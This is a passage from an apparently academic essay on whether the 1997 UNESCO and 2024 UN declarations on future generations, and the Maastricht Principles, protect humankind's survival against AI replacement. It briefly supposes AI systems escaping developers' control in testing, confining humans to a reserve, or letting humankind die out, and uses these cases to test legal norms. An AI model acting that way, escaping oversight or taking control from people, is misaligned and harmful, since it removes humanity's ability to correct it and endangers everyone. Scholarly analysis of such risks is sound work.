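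The best interpretation therefore combines two readings. Under the first sentence of Article 3, people should try to preserve the conditions for humankind to continue, which includes not destroying it. Under the second, they must not damage human life in ways that threaten its continuation or human dignity. Leaving aside whether an AI successor could itself count as humankind, the clause covers human extinction through AI on all four readings. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for slower and less violent kinds of replacement.

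### Could the clause justify pressure to have children?

Critics could object that a duty to perpetuate humankind gives governments an excuse to interfere with people's reproductive lives. A government worried about falling birth rates could restrict contraception and cite the UNESCO declaration to justify it.

The wording weighs against reading this as a duty on each person to have children. The duty falls on "the present generations" collectively, and a generation can continue humankind without every member having children. Efforts to perpetuate humankind must also respect the dignity of the human person, and forcing a woman to bear a child for the benefit of the species treats her as a means of producing people. The preamble describes full respect for human rights as an essential basis for protecting future generations. It also refers to the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights,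 which recognises founding a family as a right, not a duty.

Article 2 guarantees present and future generations freedom of choice, but only over political, economic and social systems, and "social systems" would have to be stretched to include the number of one's children. The article's opening condition, due regard to human rights and fundamental freedoms, is more relevant than the freedom of choice itself.

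The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023), written by human rights experts, state that nothing in them obliges anyone to give birth or gives embryos or foetuses a right to be born. They also exclude any reading that would interfere with the bodily autonomy of people who can become pregnant. The 58 people who endorsed the principles did so in a personal capacity, so this is not an official interpretation of anything UNESCO adopted. It is also easier for these experts to rule out a duty to give birth, because they define future generations as people who do not exist yet "but will exist", and one can owe such people a great deal without having to bring anyone into existence. UNESCO's clause is about humankind continuing at all, so it raises the question of births more directly.

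*A Five-Year Review of Progress Made Towards Implementing the Programme of Action*, which followed up the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, reprints the 1997 Declaration as an annex and has a section on protecting people's rights to health, including reproductive health. The review apparently treats the two as compatible, but printing them together is only weak evidence that they are.

The clause is harder to apply if everybody freely decides not to have children, because humankind would then end without anyone violating anyone's dignity. It would give governments a reason to make parenthood easier, with money, childcare or fertility treatment, but would not permit them to go further. If those measures failed, humankind would die out even though the last generation had striven to perpetuate it.

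### Could the clause ban all enhancement?

The objection about enhancement is harder to answer because the absolute wording supports it. If nobody may undermine the nature and form of human life in any way whatsoever, then heritable gene therapy and brain implants that improve memory might be forbidden. Some people would welcome this result, but others would object to a 1997 document blocking treatments for hereditary diseases.

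The verb "undermined" already excludes many cases from the prohibition. A treatment that removes a fatal disease from a family does not undermine human life in any ordinary sense, and the French and Spanish verbs also imply damage. If, as argued above, "consequently" limits the prohibition to changes that threaten perpetuation or dignity, it excludes still more. Article 6 also protects the genome "in full respect of the dignity of the human person and human rights", so the drafters did not mean to protect the genome at the expense of the people who carry it.

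The Maastricht principles are an example of a less absolute rule. Liebenberg and colleagues count the use of reproductive technologies as a violation if they threaten future people's rights, such as the rights to health, bodily integrity and equality. They want states to regulate research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk, including genetic engineering, and to prohibit such research "where appropriate". This allows a regulator to approve a safe therapy and reject a dangerous one. UNESCO's delegates could have written something similar, and a critic will point out that they chose "in any way whatsoever" instead.

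People on both sides appeal to dignity, so it does not settle the question either. Someone who wants to spare her children a hereditary illness can claim that respecting her dignity includes respecting that choice. Opponents reply that designing a child violates the child's dignity, and UNESCO raised the same concern about germ-line interventions in its genome declaration. The wording of Article 3 cannot resolve this dispute, but it does rule out the extreme position that every alteration of the human body is forbidden. It applies most clearly to changes that would leave people unable to have human descendants or to live as persons with a will of their own.

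## What the 2024 UN Declaration promises and what it leaves out

The 2024 Declaration has no counterpart to Article 3 of the UNESCO text, on perpetuating humankind. The leaders who adopted it promised to consider future people in almost everything governments do, including vaccines and school sport, but not to ensure that future people will exist. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed a promise to ensure this in 2023, using UNESCO's clause as his model, but it was missing from the first draft that states negotiated.

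### The structure of the text

In the preamble, the leaders listed earlier agreements that they stood by and defined future generations. They then set out ten guiding principles that they "will observe", on subjects such as peace, human rights, poverty, the environment and technology. After these come thirteen commitments that they "pledge" to carry out and nine actions for doing so, the last of which concerns the UN's own institutions.

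The declaration gives governments the "primary role and responsibility" for future generations. It mentions private bodies twice, once as partners that governments should cooperate with and once as possible holders of cultural property that should be returned to its country of origin. The request to return such property could apply to a museum or an art dealer, but the declaration contains no request addressed to companies that build AI.

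The phrase "needs and interests", which also appears in Article 1 of the 1997 Declaration, occurs eleven times in the published 2024 Declaration, but the leaders never specified which ones they meant.

### Four passages on the human future

The Declaration defines future generations as those "who will inherit this planet". The word "will" implies that they are certain to exist. That assumption is harmless in a policy on pensions or public debt, but a norm against human extinction has to cover the case in which they never exist.

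The definition also doesn't say that these generations must be human, but the rest of the text fairly clearly rules out claiming that AI successors would be the next generation to inherit the planet. The leaders went on to promise future generations health care and education, and referred to future persons with disabilities. Guterres had defined the term as all the people who will come after us.

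In the ninth commitment, the leaders pledged to harness the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and to "mitigate the associated risks" through governance at all levels. This covers AI, including the risk that it wipes people out, since the wording doesn't limit the pledge to small risks. But mitigating a risk only means reducing it, and a government could claim to have done that by passing a modest safety law. More than half of the commitment concerns sharing technology, including its transfer to developing countries. If a state wanted to restrict the spread of advanced AI, other states could quote the same commitment against it.

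Only in the tenth commitment did the leaders address whether people will have enough children. They promised to cooperate in responding to demographic trends "such as rapid population growth, declining birth rates and ageing populations". They did not call for more births or fewer, and since they listed growth and decline together, they evidently regarded both as matters for ordinary policy. The principles also recognise "family-friendly and family-oriented policies" as contributing to sustainable development. This is the closest the text comes to encouraging births, and it falls far short of stating a duty to perpetuate humankind.

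Finally, under the fourth action, governments should invest in capacity to prepare for and respond to "future global shocks, crises and challenges". Most of the passage applies only if people survive the shock, since the leaders wanted to spare the poorest an unfair share of the costs of restoration and adaptation, and extinction would leave nobody to restore or adapt. But they also wanted governments to use planning and foresight to "avoid" risks, which is the only approach that works against a disaster without survivors. Together with the technology commitment, this passage is the best support in the declaration for a norm against AI replacement.

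### Words that do not occur

The declaration does not contain the words "survival", "extinction", "existential", "perpetuation", "humankind", "species" or "catastrophic". "Humanity" occurs once, in a principle about a clean environment "where humanity lives in harmony with nature". The declaration mentions risk six times but never distinguishes a risk to everyone from the risk of a flood or a debt crisis.

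A word search is a crude test because a text can protect something without naming it. The declaration arguably protects human survival by implication, since a government that let humankind die out would not have safeguarded anybody's needs and interests. This argument assumes that people who never come to exist have interests that can be neglected, which philosophers dispute. An explicit clause on human survival would not have depended on that assumption.

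By contrast, the Pact for the Future, to which the declaration is annexed, does mention "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", in the second paragraph of the draft resolution before the UN General Assembly. That paragraph describes the state of the world in general terms and does not name AI or any other danger. It warns of "persistent crisis and breakdown", which sounds more like people living badly than dying out.

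The leaders did not define an existential risk in that paragraph. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a global risk that threatens to permanently curtail humanity's potential to continue a desirable existence. This includes extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Permanence is central to this definition, and the negotiators also softened the Pact on that point. In revision 2 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 17 July, the world risked tipping "irreversibly" into crisis and breakdown, but the negotiators had removed that word by September.

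The paragraph can still help interpret the declaration, because the Pact and its annexes form a single resolution, which makes the paragraph part of the declaration's context. If a government claimed that "global shocks" in the declaration meant only recessions and epidemics, others could point out that the same leaders, on the same day, had said that the world already faces existential risks. But the paragraph only describes the danger and does not promise to prevent it, so it cannot replace the missing clause.

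### How the promise of survival disappeared

The drafting began in June 2022, when the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of the Netherlands and Fiji to lead consultations. They received 75 written submissions and collected the main ideas in an "elements paper" that September. In their covering letter, the ambassadors cautioned that they could not reflect every view, that some views diverged, and that states had not negotiated the paper (Brandt and Prasad, 2022).

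Guterres quoted the elements paper at length in the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), a policy brief for the coming summit. According to one passage he quoted, it is up to people now living to "halt and prevent" any development that "could threaten the survival of future generations", with climate change, conflict and new technologies as examples. This passage comes closer to a norm against AI replacement than anything else in the declaration's drafting history, because it concerns survival, covers technology and requires people to stop a dangerous development. In the final text, governments are only asked to mitigate the risks of such a development.

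In the same brief, Guterres listed sixteen things the declaration could do, including point (k), "Committing to the continued existence of humanity and preservation of the human species". He said this would build on Articles 3, 4 and 5 of the 1997 Declaration. Article 3 is the perpetuation clause, and the other two concern the Earth and its environment, so he apparently took human survival to include preserving the conditions for it. That supports the broader reading of UNESCO's text, although a Secretary-General's view 26 years later is not strong evidence of what UNESCO's members meant.

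Several of his other points would also have helped:

- states would recognise that they live in an era of "existential threats";
- they would recognise a duty to protect future generations from foreseeable harms;
- they would recognise the worth of future people's freedom of choice, building on UNESCO's Article 2;
- they could set up a commission on future generations under the General Assembly.

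In his policy brief, Guterres wrote that "some States" had asked for a firm commitment to identify, manage and monitor global existential risks, but he did not name them in that passage. Outside government, the clearest advocates were Hale and colleagues (three Oxford scholars and the head of a Washington think tank). They wanted existential risk to be one of only four subjects in the declaration and were particularly concerned about AI systems "not aligned with human values". They also saw the problem with the definition, and argued that a declaration should not assume that future generations will get the chance to live, but should acknowledge a collective responsibility to ensure that they do. Guterres cited an earlier version of their paper, so the idea reached his office.

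The ambassadors then consulted states again, with Jamaica replacing Fiji. They reported the results in the United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*, written towards the end of the Assembly's 2022–23 session. The paper still contains the word "survival", but only in a principle on the environment, according to which the "survival and prosperity of generations to come" depend on a sustainable planet. Technology has a separate principle, which is mostly about closing digital divides.

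In October 2023 the President of the Assembly reappointed the Dutch and Jamaican ambassadors to lead the negotiations, according to the United Nations. States then worked from the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, which omits point (k) and does not mention existential threats, freedom of choice or the 1997 Declaration. It also drops the word "survival", even from the passage on the environment.

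No negotiating draft contained a survival clause, so states did not strike one out during the negotiations. Perhaps the ambassadors expected objections and left it out to save time. A nuclear power might not have wanted to promise to preserve the human species, since critics would quote the promise against its arsenal, and other governments might have worried about what it implied for abortion or birth rates. Or perhaps nobody cared enough to insist on it. These are guesses, but the reason for the omission matters because a deliberate refusal would count against reading survival into the final text, whereas neglect would not.

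Peace Child International, a youth organisation, objected in its *Comments on the Zero Draft of the UN Declaration on Future Generations* that most of the proposed actions "barely touch the existential threats faced by future generations". It wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and fossil fuels by 2045. Its objection was not about AI, which it suggested could make the necessary global institutions cheaper. It used "existential" rather loosely, since it also proposed action against corruption and fake news under the same heading.

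### What changed between the drafts

States negotiated three revisions before the final text: the United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*. The third revision and the final text agree on the points below.

| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 and final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
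| What states reaffirm towards future generations | "obligations" | "obligations" in the Rio Declaration | "pledge" in the Rio Declaration | "pledge" in the Rio Declaration, among others |
| What future generations have in regard to prosperity | "rights" | "ability" | "opportunity" | "opportunity" |
| Principle on technology | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" technology | Adds "ethical" | As in revision 1 | "responsible and ethical use" of technology |
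| Special Envoy for Future Generations | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | "Encourage" | "Request" | "Take note of" his proposal |
| Review meeting | Every five years, as one option | Every five years, as one option | Every five years, as one option | Once, in the Assembly's 83rd session |

The change from "obligations" to "pledge" makes it harder to argue that states already considered themselves bound. Leaders who reaffirm an obligation admit that they have one, whereas a pledge can be purely political. The final text does mention obligations under international law, but these are obligations states already have, and the leaders did not say that any of them are owed to future generations.

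The new wording on technology is weaker, which matters for AI. It replaces "safe, secure and trustworthy", which describes the technology itself from the moment somebody builds it, with "responsible and ethical use", which describes what people do with it afterwards. An AI system that escaped its developers' control during testing would be unsafe technology, but it would be odd to call the escape a use of it. Negotiators also removed the words "in a constructive and safe manner" from the commitment on technology. They had marked both passages with a placeholder in revision 2, probably because they were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's annex on digital technology.

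The preamble also lost some of its wording on long-term harm. In the zero draft, states acknowledged that present challenges, if left unaddressed, "will compound harm to future generations" and "are now more foreseeable than in the past". Both phrases were gone by revision 1. The mention of foreseeability would have been useful because it is hard to blame a government for harm that nobody could have expected. Until revision 2, the draft also said that today's conduct will affect future generations "exponentially". The final text keeps only the milder statement that present decisions have an "intergenerational multiplier effect".

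Other changes added or strengthened language. Revision 2 was the first draft to mention birth rates, and it was also stronger than the zero draft on the envoy. In revision 3, negotiators added a reference to "seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons", the only mention in any draft of a specific weapon that could kill most of humanity. The final text left this reference out.

The drafts do not show which states asked for each change. PassBlue's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) claims that every sentence of the declaration was disputed for months, which may be an exaggeration but fits the number of changes. When the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia complained that the coordinators had "unilaterally decided" what to put in each document, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Russia was criticising the negotiations on the whole package, and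 in that part of its statement it did not ask for stronger language on human survival.

Hale and colleagues had wanted a text as concise as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and warned against a long list of "parochial interests and pet issues". States produced something closer to that list. Governments can find their own priorities in it, such as migration, sport or stolen antiquities, but none of them prioritized human survival to the same degree.

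### The envoy, the budget and the review of 2028

Guterres's main institutional proposal was the Special Envoy, who would advise the UN and speak for future people but have no power over governments. His predecessor had suggested a high commissioner or envoy in 2013, but states had not taken up the idea.

In October 2024, the second attempt seemed likely to succeed. Two weeks after the summit, Guterres's policy chief, Guy Ryder, announced that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks", according to the United Nations University. But in June 2025, Tilbury reports, the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and it was missing from the proposed 2026 budget. UN officials had finished the terms of reference by July 2025, too late to make a difference. *Paragraph 32(a)*, the UN page that tracks this promise, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of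 the organisation's finances and UN80, a cost-cutting and reform programme Guterres had launched earlier that year. Tilbury found it still on hold in August 2026.

Supporters of an envoy have tried to answer the financial argument against one. The IPI Global Observatory's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80 from Itself* argues that an envoy could push the UN80 reforms beyond short-term fixes. In *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, SOIF, an organisation that promotes foresight in government, proposes paying for the post with philanthropic money. This would solve the budget problem, but states might then ask whose idea of the future the envoy represented.

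Other UN work has continued more quietly. According to the United Nations' *Paragraph 31*, officials planned for a network of staff responsible for future generations to meet for the first time in early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations, in which governments press for the declaration to be carried out. On 14 July 2026 the President of the Assembly held an informal meeting on progress with the Pact as a whole.

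The European Commission has done the most outside the UN. According to Tilbury, it adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as the EU's contribution to the Pact. It plans to check major proposals for their effect on young people and to publish an index of fairness between generations. The strategy also covers housing, jobs, health care and inheritance tax. SOIF's *One Year in Practice* mentions the Dutch "Generation Test", which officials use to consider fairness between generations when making policy. SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* adds a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate and public debates in Norway about how to use the national wealth. The declaration may not have caused all of these projects, since some governments were interested in the subject long before 2024.

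These measures are mostly about how well later generations will live. They could help with survival indirectly, because a ministry used to looking fifty years ahead is more likely to notice a threat to everyone. But a test designed for pensions or housing costs compares outcomes for people who will be alive to experience them. It would need considerable changes to account for the chance that nobody will be alive.

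The next scheduled event is the high-level meeting in the General Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028. The Assembly also agreed, in paragraph 17, to review the whole Pact and its 58 actions at the beginning of that session. The Secretary-General has to submit a report first. Officials were due to start collecting material for it from UN bodies by 31 March 2026. *Paragraph 32(c)*, the UN page that tracks the report, listed this step as "not started" and internal consultations on the report's structure as planned for the second quarter of 2026. Governments could use the meeting to propose the survival commitment again, but they would have to raise it themselves, because a report on the existing thirteen commitments has no obvious place for it.

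## Responsibilities of present generations or rights of future ones

In 1997 UNESCO's delegates wrote about the responsibilities of present generations, after the Executive Board turned away from a draft that gave rights to future ones. In 2024 world leaders at the UN promised to safeguard future people's "needs and interests", which are not rights either. The difference matters when a government neglects its responsibilities and somebody wants to stop it, since a government that takes them seriously will do most of what rights would require.

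### What a right adds to a responsibility

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld published a scheme that lawyers still use for distinguishing the meanings of "a right". In the strict sense, he argued, a right is a claim on somebody else's conduct, and it always comes with a duty. If Anna has lent Ben 100 euros, her right to repayment and his duty to repay are the same relation, described from each side. Hohfeld distinguished claims from powers, which are abilities to change a legal position. Anna has the power to cancel the debt, or to sue Ben if he doesn't pay.

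Hohfeld's pairing of duties with rights covers only duties that people owe to each other, so responsibilities towards future generations do not automatically give those generations rights. The law also contains duties without a matching right. A driver has to stop at a red light on an empty road, for example, although she would violate nobody's rights by driving on. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin called such duties "absolute" and counted duties concerning animals among them. They are also called undirected duties, which require people to bring about or protect something but are owed to no one in particular. Ben's duty, by contrast, is directed, because he owes it to Anna and wrongs her if he breaks it.

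The title of the 1997 Declaration refers to responsibilities "towards" future generations, which suggests that the responsibilities are owed to them. Under Article 3, people should strive to perpetuate humankind, but the article does not mention future generations or specify to whom, if anyone, people owe this effort.

A duty owed to no one in particular can still have legal consequences, because the law can let someone sue who holds no right of their own. In England, people can leave money for a charitable purpose, such as protecting a stretch of coast, without naming anyone who should benefit. Nobody has a personal right to the money, but if the trustees spend it on themselves, the Attorney General can take them to court. UNESCO's delegates gave no one a similar power and left out the implementation body that experts had proposed in 1996.

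If future people have rights, a government that violates those rights wrongs them, and a lawyer can bring a case in their name. If people now living only have a responsibility, a critic can call the government irresponsible, but she needs some other rule to give her standing to bring a case. A right-holder's representative must pursue that client's interests, as a lawyer does for a small child, while an official who supervises a responsibility acts for the public and may weigh future people's interests against those of today's pensioners. Victims of a rights violation can normally demand compensation or restoration, whereas breach of a duty owed to no one in particular leads more naturally to an order to stop, a fine or a critical report.

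### Whether people who do not exist yet can have rights

The American law professor Edith Brown Weiss made the best-known legal case for rights for future generations in the 1980s. In her theory, each generation is both a trustee of the planet's natural and cultural heritage, holding it for later generations, and a beneficiary entitled to use it. Each generation must conserve later generations' options by keeping resources and knowledge diverse enough for them to solve their own problems, pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, and give its own members fair access to what they inherited. Later generations have "planetary rights" that correspond to these duties.

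Anthony D'Amato, another American law professor, attacked the theory in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1990. He used the non-identity problem to argue that almost any large environmental policy changes who will be born, so no particular future person could have claimed a different policy. He concluded that the reason not to ruin the planet must lie somewhere other than in future people's rights. Brown Weiss replied in the same journal that planetary rights belong to each generation as a group, whoever and however many its members turn out to be, and that a guardian can enforce them for the whole group.

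The reply works fairly well for pollution. People in 2150 will need clean water whoever they are, and a town should likewise build a safe school even if it doesn't know which children will enrol. But the reply assumes that there will be future people. If no more children were born in the town, it would be hard to say whose rights the builders of an unsafe school had violated.

The economist Wilfred Beckerman had a simpler objection that does not depend on who will be born. He argued that having a right is a property, like being tall, and that only people who exist can have properties. Skillington (2018), in *Changing Perspectives on Natural Resource Heritage, Human Rights, and Intergenerational Justice*, discusses him alongside the political philosopher Hillel Steiner, who holds that only someone able to exercise a right can have it. Future people cannot enforce anything against the living,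 so on this view they have no rights against the living. According to Skillington, opponents of such rights may still accept a moral responsibility to consider future people's interests, but they do not regard it as a constraint on economic growth.

Steiner's condition seems too strict, because most people think newborn babies have some rights, and babies cannot enforce them either. Skillington prefers an account that goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which somebody has a right if their interest is important enough to justify imposing a duty on others. She argues that no single future person's interest in clean air would justify strict limits on everyone today, but that the interests of all future people together would. She overstates her legal case, though, when she cites a UNESCO declaration on the human rights of future generations. Only the experts' text of 1994 had a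 title like that, and UNESCO never adopted it.

Another answer to Beckerman's objection is that rights can be conditional on later existence. Suppose a company buries toxic waste in drums that will leak in eighty years. Nobody who will drink the water has been born, but once those people exist they will have a right not to be poisoned, and it would be odd if the company could escape blame because it buried the waste before they were born. The right has to exist when the harm occurs, not when the company acts, so this answer does not require non-existent people to have properties now.

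The answer is also limited because, if nobody who could drink the water is ever born, the condition is never met and the company has violated no future person's right.

### The Maastricht Principles and their commentary

The fullest attempt to write such rights into law is the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations*, which experts adopted in February 2023 after almost six years of work. Members of the drafting group explain the 36 principles in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025), a 253-page article in *Human Rights Quarterly*. In *Safeguarding human rights for future generations*, Cegonho (2024) told the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, that the principles are "not legally binding per se". The experts wanted both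 to clarify existing law and to develop it progressively, and it is not always clear which a given principle does.

Basson and colleagues claim that future generations are already entitled to all human rights, partly because no human rights instrument limits those rights to people alive today. This is an argument from silence. Under the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, each state undertakes to secure rights to individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, which is hard to read as including unborn people. Statements by UN bodies support the claim better. In 2022, for instance, the General Assembly referred to the enjoyment of all human rights "for present and future generations".

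Some of the duties the experts derive from these rights are very demanding. States may not value future lives less than present ones, or discount the harm that present conduct does to them. Anyone who wants to continue conduct that may violate future people's rights bears the burden of proof, which grows with the scale and irreversibility of the threat. Future people need representatives, such as guardians, ombudspersons or members of parliament in designated seats, and these representatives must be able to go to court. Remedies include restitution, compensation and a public apology.

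The experts also included a trusteeship principle, under which each generation must "act as trustees of the Earth for future generations". Basson and colleagues draw on Brown Weiss to describe this duty as fiduciary, which means that trustees act in the interest of later generations and do not own what they manage. They cite UNESCO's perpetuation clause in a footnote to this principle, which is sensible because the clause also states a duty. But the trust consists of the Earth and its natural and cultural heritage. Humankind is the trustee and beneficiary, and the experts did not make humankind's survival a separate duty of the trustees.

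They seem to have taken human survival for granted. In the preamble they describe human generations as an "unbroken continuum", and their definition of future generations covers only people who will exist. Basson and colleagues explain that international law gives no future person a right to be born, and that the rights in the principles belong to people who will come into being, "not those that necessarily ought to exist". National, ethnic, racial and religious groups do have a collective right against attempts to destroy them by preventing births, which would be genocide. Basson and colleagues do not consider humankind as a whole in this passage.

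They had a practical reason for caution, the risk to reproductive autonomy, which OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* also names. To guard against it, Basson and colleagues insist that a person comes into existence only at birth. That seems to conflict with the claim that people who will be born in 2180 already have rights. The two are consistent if the rights are conditional, so that duties bind people today but the rights themselves begin at birth. Basson and colleagues come close to this view in their example of Mumbai's residents in 2180. If those residents will foreseeably lack fundamental rights unless people now refrain from something, people now owe them that restraint. The argument does not imply a duty to ensure that Mumbai has residents in 2180.

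The experts' list of violations of future people's rights includes developing or using AI systems "that threaten the full enjoyment of human rights". Basson and colleagues add that certain forms of AI development may pose "serious threats to human existence", and that people may not yet appreciate the extent of these threats. They give no source for this and move on to unemployment, discrimination and disinformation. They also cite the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which in 2021 called for AI and other technologies with far-reaching consequences to remain under "meaningful human control". That demand is closer to the problem of AI replacement, because people could lose control long before they died out.

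OpenGlobalRights considers the recognition of future people as right-holders the principles' most important contribution, and contrasts it with the references to "interests" in recent UN texts. The governments that negotiated the 2024 Declaration did not follow the experts, perhaps more because of the risk of lawsuits than for philosophical reasons. Skillington quotes a 2011 World Bank report on human rights in the climate negotiations, according to which developing countries feared that others would use human rights to block their development or attach conditions to adaptation funds, while industrialised countries feared new legal obligations across borders. Governments may have had similar worries in 2024, but this is only a guess. The phrase "needs and interests" still has some use, because on Raz's account rights protect interests, so a later text could base a right on it.

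### Who has to act

The table compares the duties in the two declarations with those that the experts proposed.

| | 1997 Declaration | 2024 Declaration | Maastricht Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Promote the declaration's ideals and encourage their application | Observe the principles and carry out the commitments, with the "primary role and responsibility" | Respect, protect and fulfil future people's rights, and control private actors |
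| International organisations | As for states | One action, on the UN's own institutions | Respect the rights and help states to uphold them |
| Companies | As for states, as "private bodies" | No duty of their own; governments should cooperate with them | Avoid harm, assess risks in advance and remedy damage |
| Individuals | As for states, and also as members of the present generations | No duty of their own | Respect and promote the rights |

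Most duties in the 1997 Declaration, including the one to perpetuate humankind, fall on "the present generations". This means everyone alive, so the duty is easy to ignore because each person can wait for others to act. It makes sense to expect more from those who can do more. An engineer who trains advanced AI systems can affect humanity's survival in a way that most people can't, and a government that can stop the engineer's employer has even more influence. UNESCO's delegates did not divide responsibility this way, but the leaders who adopted the 2024 UN declaration partly did by giving governments the main role.

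A company does not belong to any generation, because it is not born in the relevant sense and may outlive its founders. But an AI company's directors and staff do belong to one, and Article 12 covers the company itself as a private body. A company that knowingly built a system likely to end humankind would not be promoting respect for the declaration's ideals, but the article is mainly about education and publicity, and reading it as a safety rule would stretch its meaning.

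International law generally reaches companies through the states that regulate them. The experts at Maastricht wanted businesses to be directly accountable under international law, with a duty to investigate how their products are likely to affect future people. They also wanted states to stop companies under their jurisdiction from creating foreseeable risks for future people in other countries. That duty would be important for AI because a handful of states host the leading developers, but everybody would suffer the consequences of replacement.

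Not all courts accept that such duties extend across borders. In April 2024, as Cegonho reports, the European Court of Human Rights rejected as inadmissible a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. It held that the applicants were under Portugal's jurisdiction alone, even though emissions from the other countries might affect them. By the same reasoning, a resident of Lisbon could hardly take France to that court over an AI system built in Paris. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights is more willing to recognise duties across borders, at least for environmental damage.

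### Evidence from courts, constitutions and law professors

Judges have protected future generations in several environmental cases, usually by relying on living claimants. In Colombia, 25 young people sued over deforestation in the Amazon, and in 2018 the Supreme Court found that the government had violated the rights of present and future generations. In Germany, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the climate law left too much of the burden to later years. It combined a constitutional responsibility towards future generations with fundamental rights, which it called "intertemporal guarantees of freedom". A Dutch environmental group acting for present and future generations also won stricter emission targets.

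The European Court partly solved the problem of standing in a case that four women and an association of more than 2,500 older women brought against Switzerland. It allowed associations to bring climate cases without showing that the threat affected their members personally. One of its reasons was that future generations cannot take part in today's decisions. But the association still acted on behalf of living individuals, and the court continued to reject complaints by people who merely think that a law violates the Convention. An association could perhaps bring a similar case against a government that failed to regulate dangerous AI, though the judges were writing about climate change and relied in part on environmental agreements.

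The Inter-American Court also cited the Maastricht Principles in a 2023 judgment against Peru, in a passage about the rights of girls and boys. None of these cases shows that a court would accept a complaint whose only alleged wrong was that future people would not exist.

Basson and colleagues report that 41% of the world's constitutions explicitly protect future generations, a figure they take from a 2021 working paper by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler. "Protect" may be too strong, since their examples include the preambles of the Swiss and Ukrainian constitutions, and a preamble normally gives nobody a legal claim. The figure also doesn't distinguish between rights and responsibilities. Germany's constitution is counted because it gives the state a responsibility to preserve the natural foundations of life, and many of the other provisions are also about the environment. The figure is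 good evidence that concern for future generations is widespread, but much weaker evidence that states recognise future generations as having rights, let alone that states consider themselves bound to keep humankind in existence.

For *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 law professors in English-speaking countries about how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. On average, the professors wanted people living over a hundred years from now to have more than three times as much protection as they thought the law gave them. About 72% considered law one of the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future. Professors who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, and law professors have an obvious reason to think well of law. The main result is about what the law should be, so it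 cannot show that future people already have rights.

Official reports can make agreement among states look stronger than it is. Cegonho writes that states have agreed on a responsibility to prevent developments that could threaten the survival of future generations. But his source is the 2022 elements paper, which states had not negotiated, and the final declaration left out the sentence he relies on.

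### Victims and claimants after AI replacement

Suppose AI systems keep a remnant of humanity in a reserve, and the people there have children. Those descendants exist and have no say in how they live. The Maastricht Principles list self-determination among future people's rights, so the descendants are victims under a rights model. Now suppose the systems let humankind die out instead. The definition of future generations then covers only people born before the end, so the AI developers have not violated the rights of anyone who would otherwise have been born later. Under the rights model, the reserve is easier to condemn than extinction, although most people would consider extinction at least as bad.

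Living people would be victims if the AI systems killed them, and they could rely on their own right to life. But that right doesn't help if the last generation grows old in comfort and dies of natural causes. A supporter of future people's rights could reply that nobody knows in advance whether humankind will end, so a government should treat future people as likely right-holders and protect them from the risk. This is reasonable as policy, but if humankind does end, the people it was supposed to protect never exist, and if it doesn't, they may have suffered no harm.

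A responsibility to perpetuate humankind avoids this difficulty, at least if it is owed to no one in particular. People who let humankind end would have failed in it whether or not they had wronged anybody. However, such a responsibility gives no particular person a right to complain. A parliament could solve this by giving a public prosecutor, an ombudsman or any citizen the power to sue, much as English law gives the Attorney General power over charities, but neither declaration requires it. Compensation and apologies are worthless after extinction, so the claimant would also need to be able to ask a court to stop a dangerous project while it was still under way.

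## Whether duties to future people can forbid there being none

People can satisfy a duty to safeguard the interests of every future person by making sure there are no future people. Suppose Carla promises her neighbour to feed any kittens his cat has while he is abroad. If she has the cat neutered and no kittens are born, she has kept her promise, though she may have wronged the neighbour in some other way.

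Like Carla's promise, duties to future people usually require protecting the interests of every future person. Logicians call a statement about every member of a group "vacuously true" when the group has no members. If nobody lives after 2150, it is vacuously true that everyone alive then has clean water.

A duty to ensure that someone exists is different, because a world without people would violate it. If Carla had promised that there would be kittens by autumn, neutering the cat would have broken her promise. UNESCO's perpetuation clause imposes this kind of duty, because perpetuating humankind requires that people continue to exist.

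### A choice between two policies

Suppose a world government has to choose between two policies. Under policy A, 10 billion people are alive in 2150. Of these, 100 million have a just complaint against the people who chose the policy, perhaps because their land has become too hot to farm. The other 9.9 billion live well. Under policy B, people stop having children, the last people die peacefully of old age, and nobody is alive in 2150. Assume for now that everyone alive today would be equally happy with either policy.

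A government that only tries to minimise future people's complaints has to choose B, because B produces none and A produces 100 million. Even if A were improved until only one of its 10 billion people had a just complaint, the government would still have to choose B.

The government could repair the rule by minimising the share of people with complaints, but under B that share is zero divided by zero, so the rule gives no answer. It could compare only policies under which somebody exists, but then the rule would not cover B. Or it could count the 9.9 billion good lives in favour of A. This gives the answer most people want, but it is no longer a rule about complaints, and it assumes that the goodness of a life is a reason to create it, which many philosophers deny.

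### The non-identity problem and the procreation asymmetry

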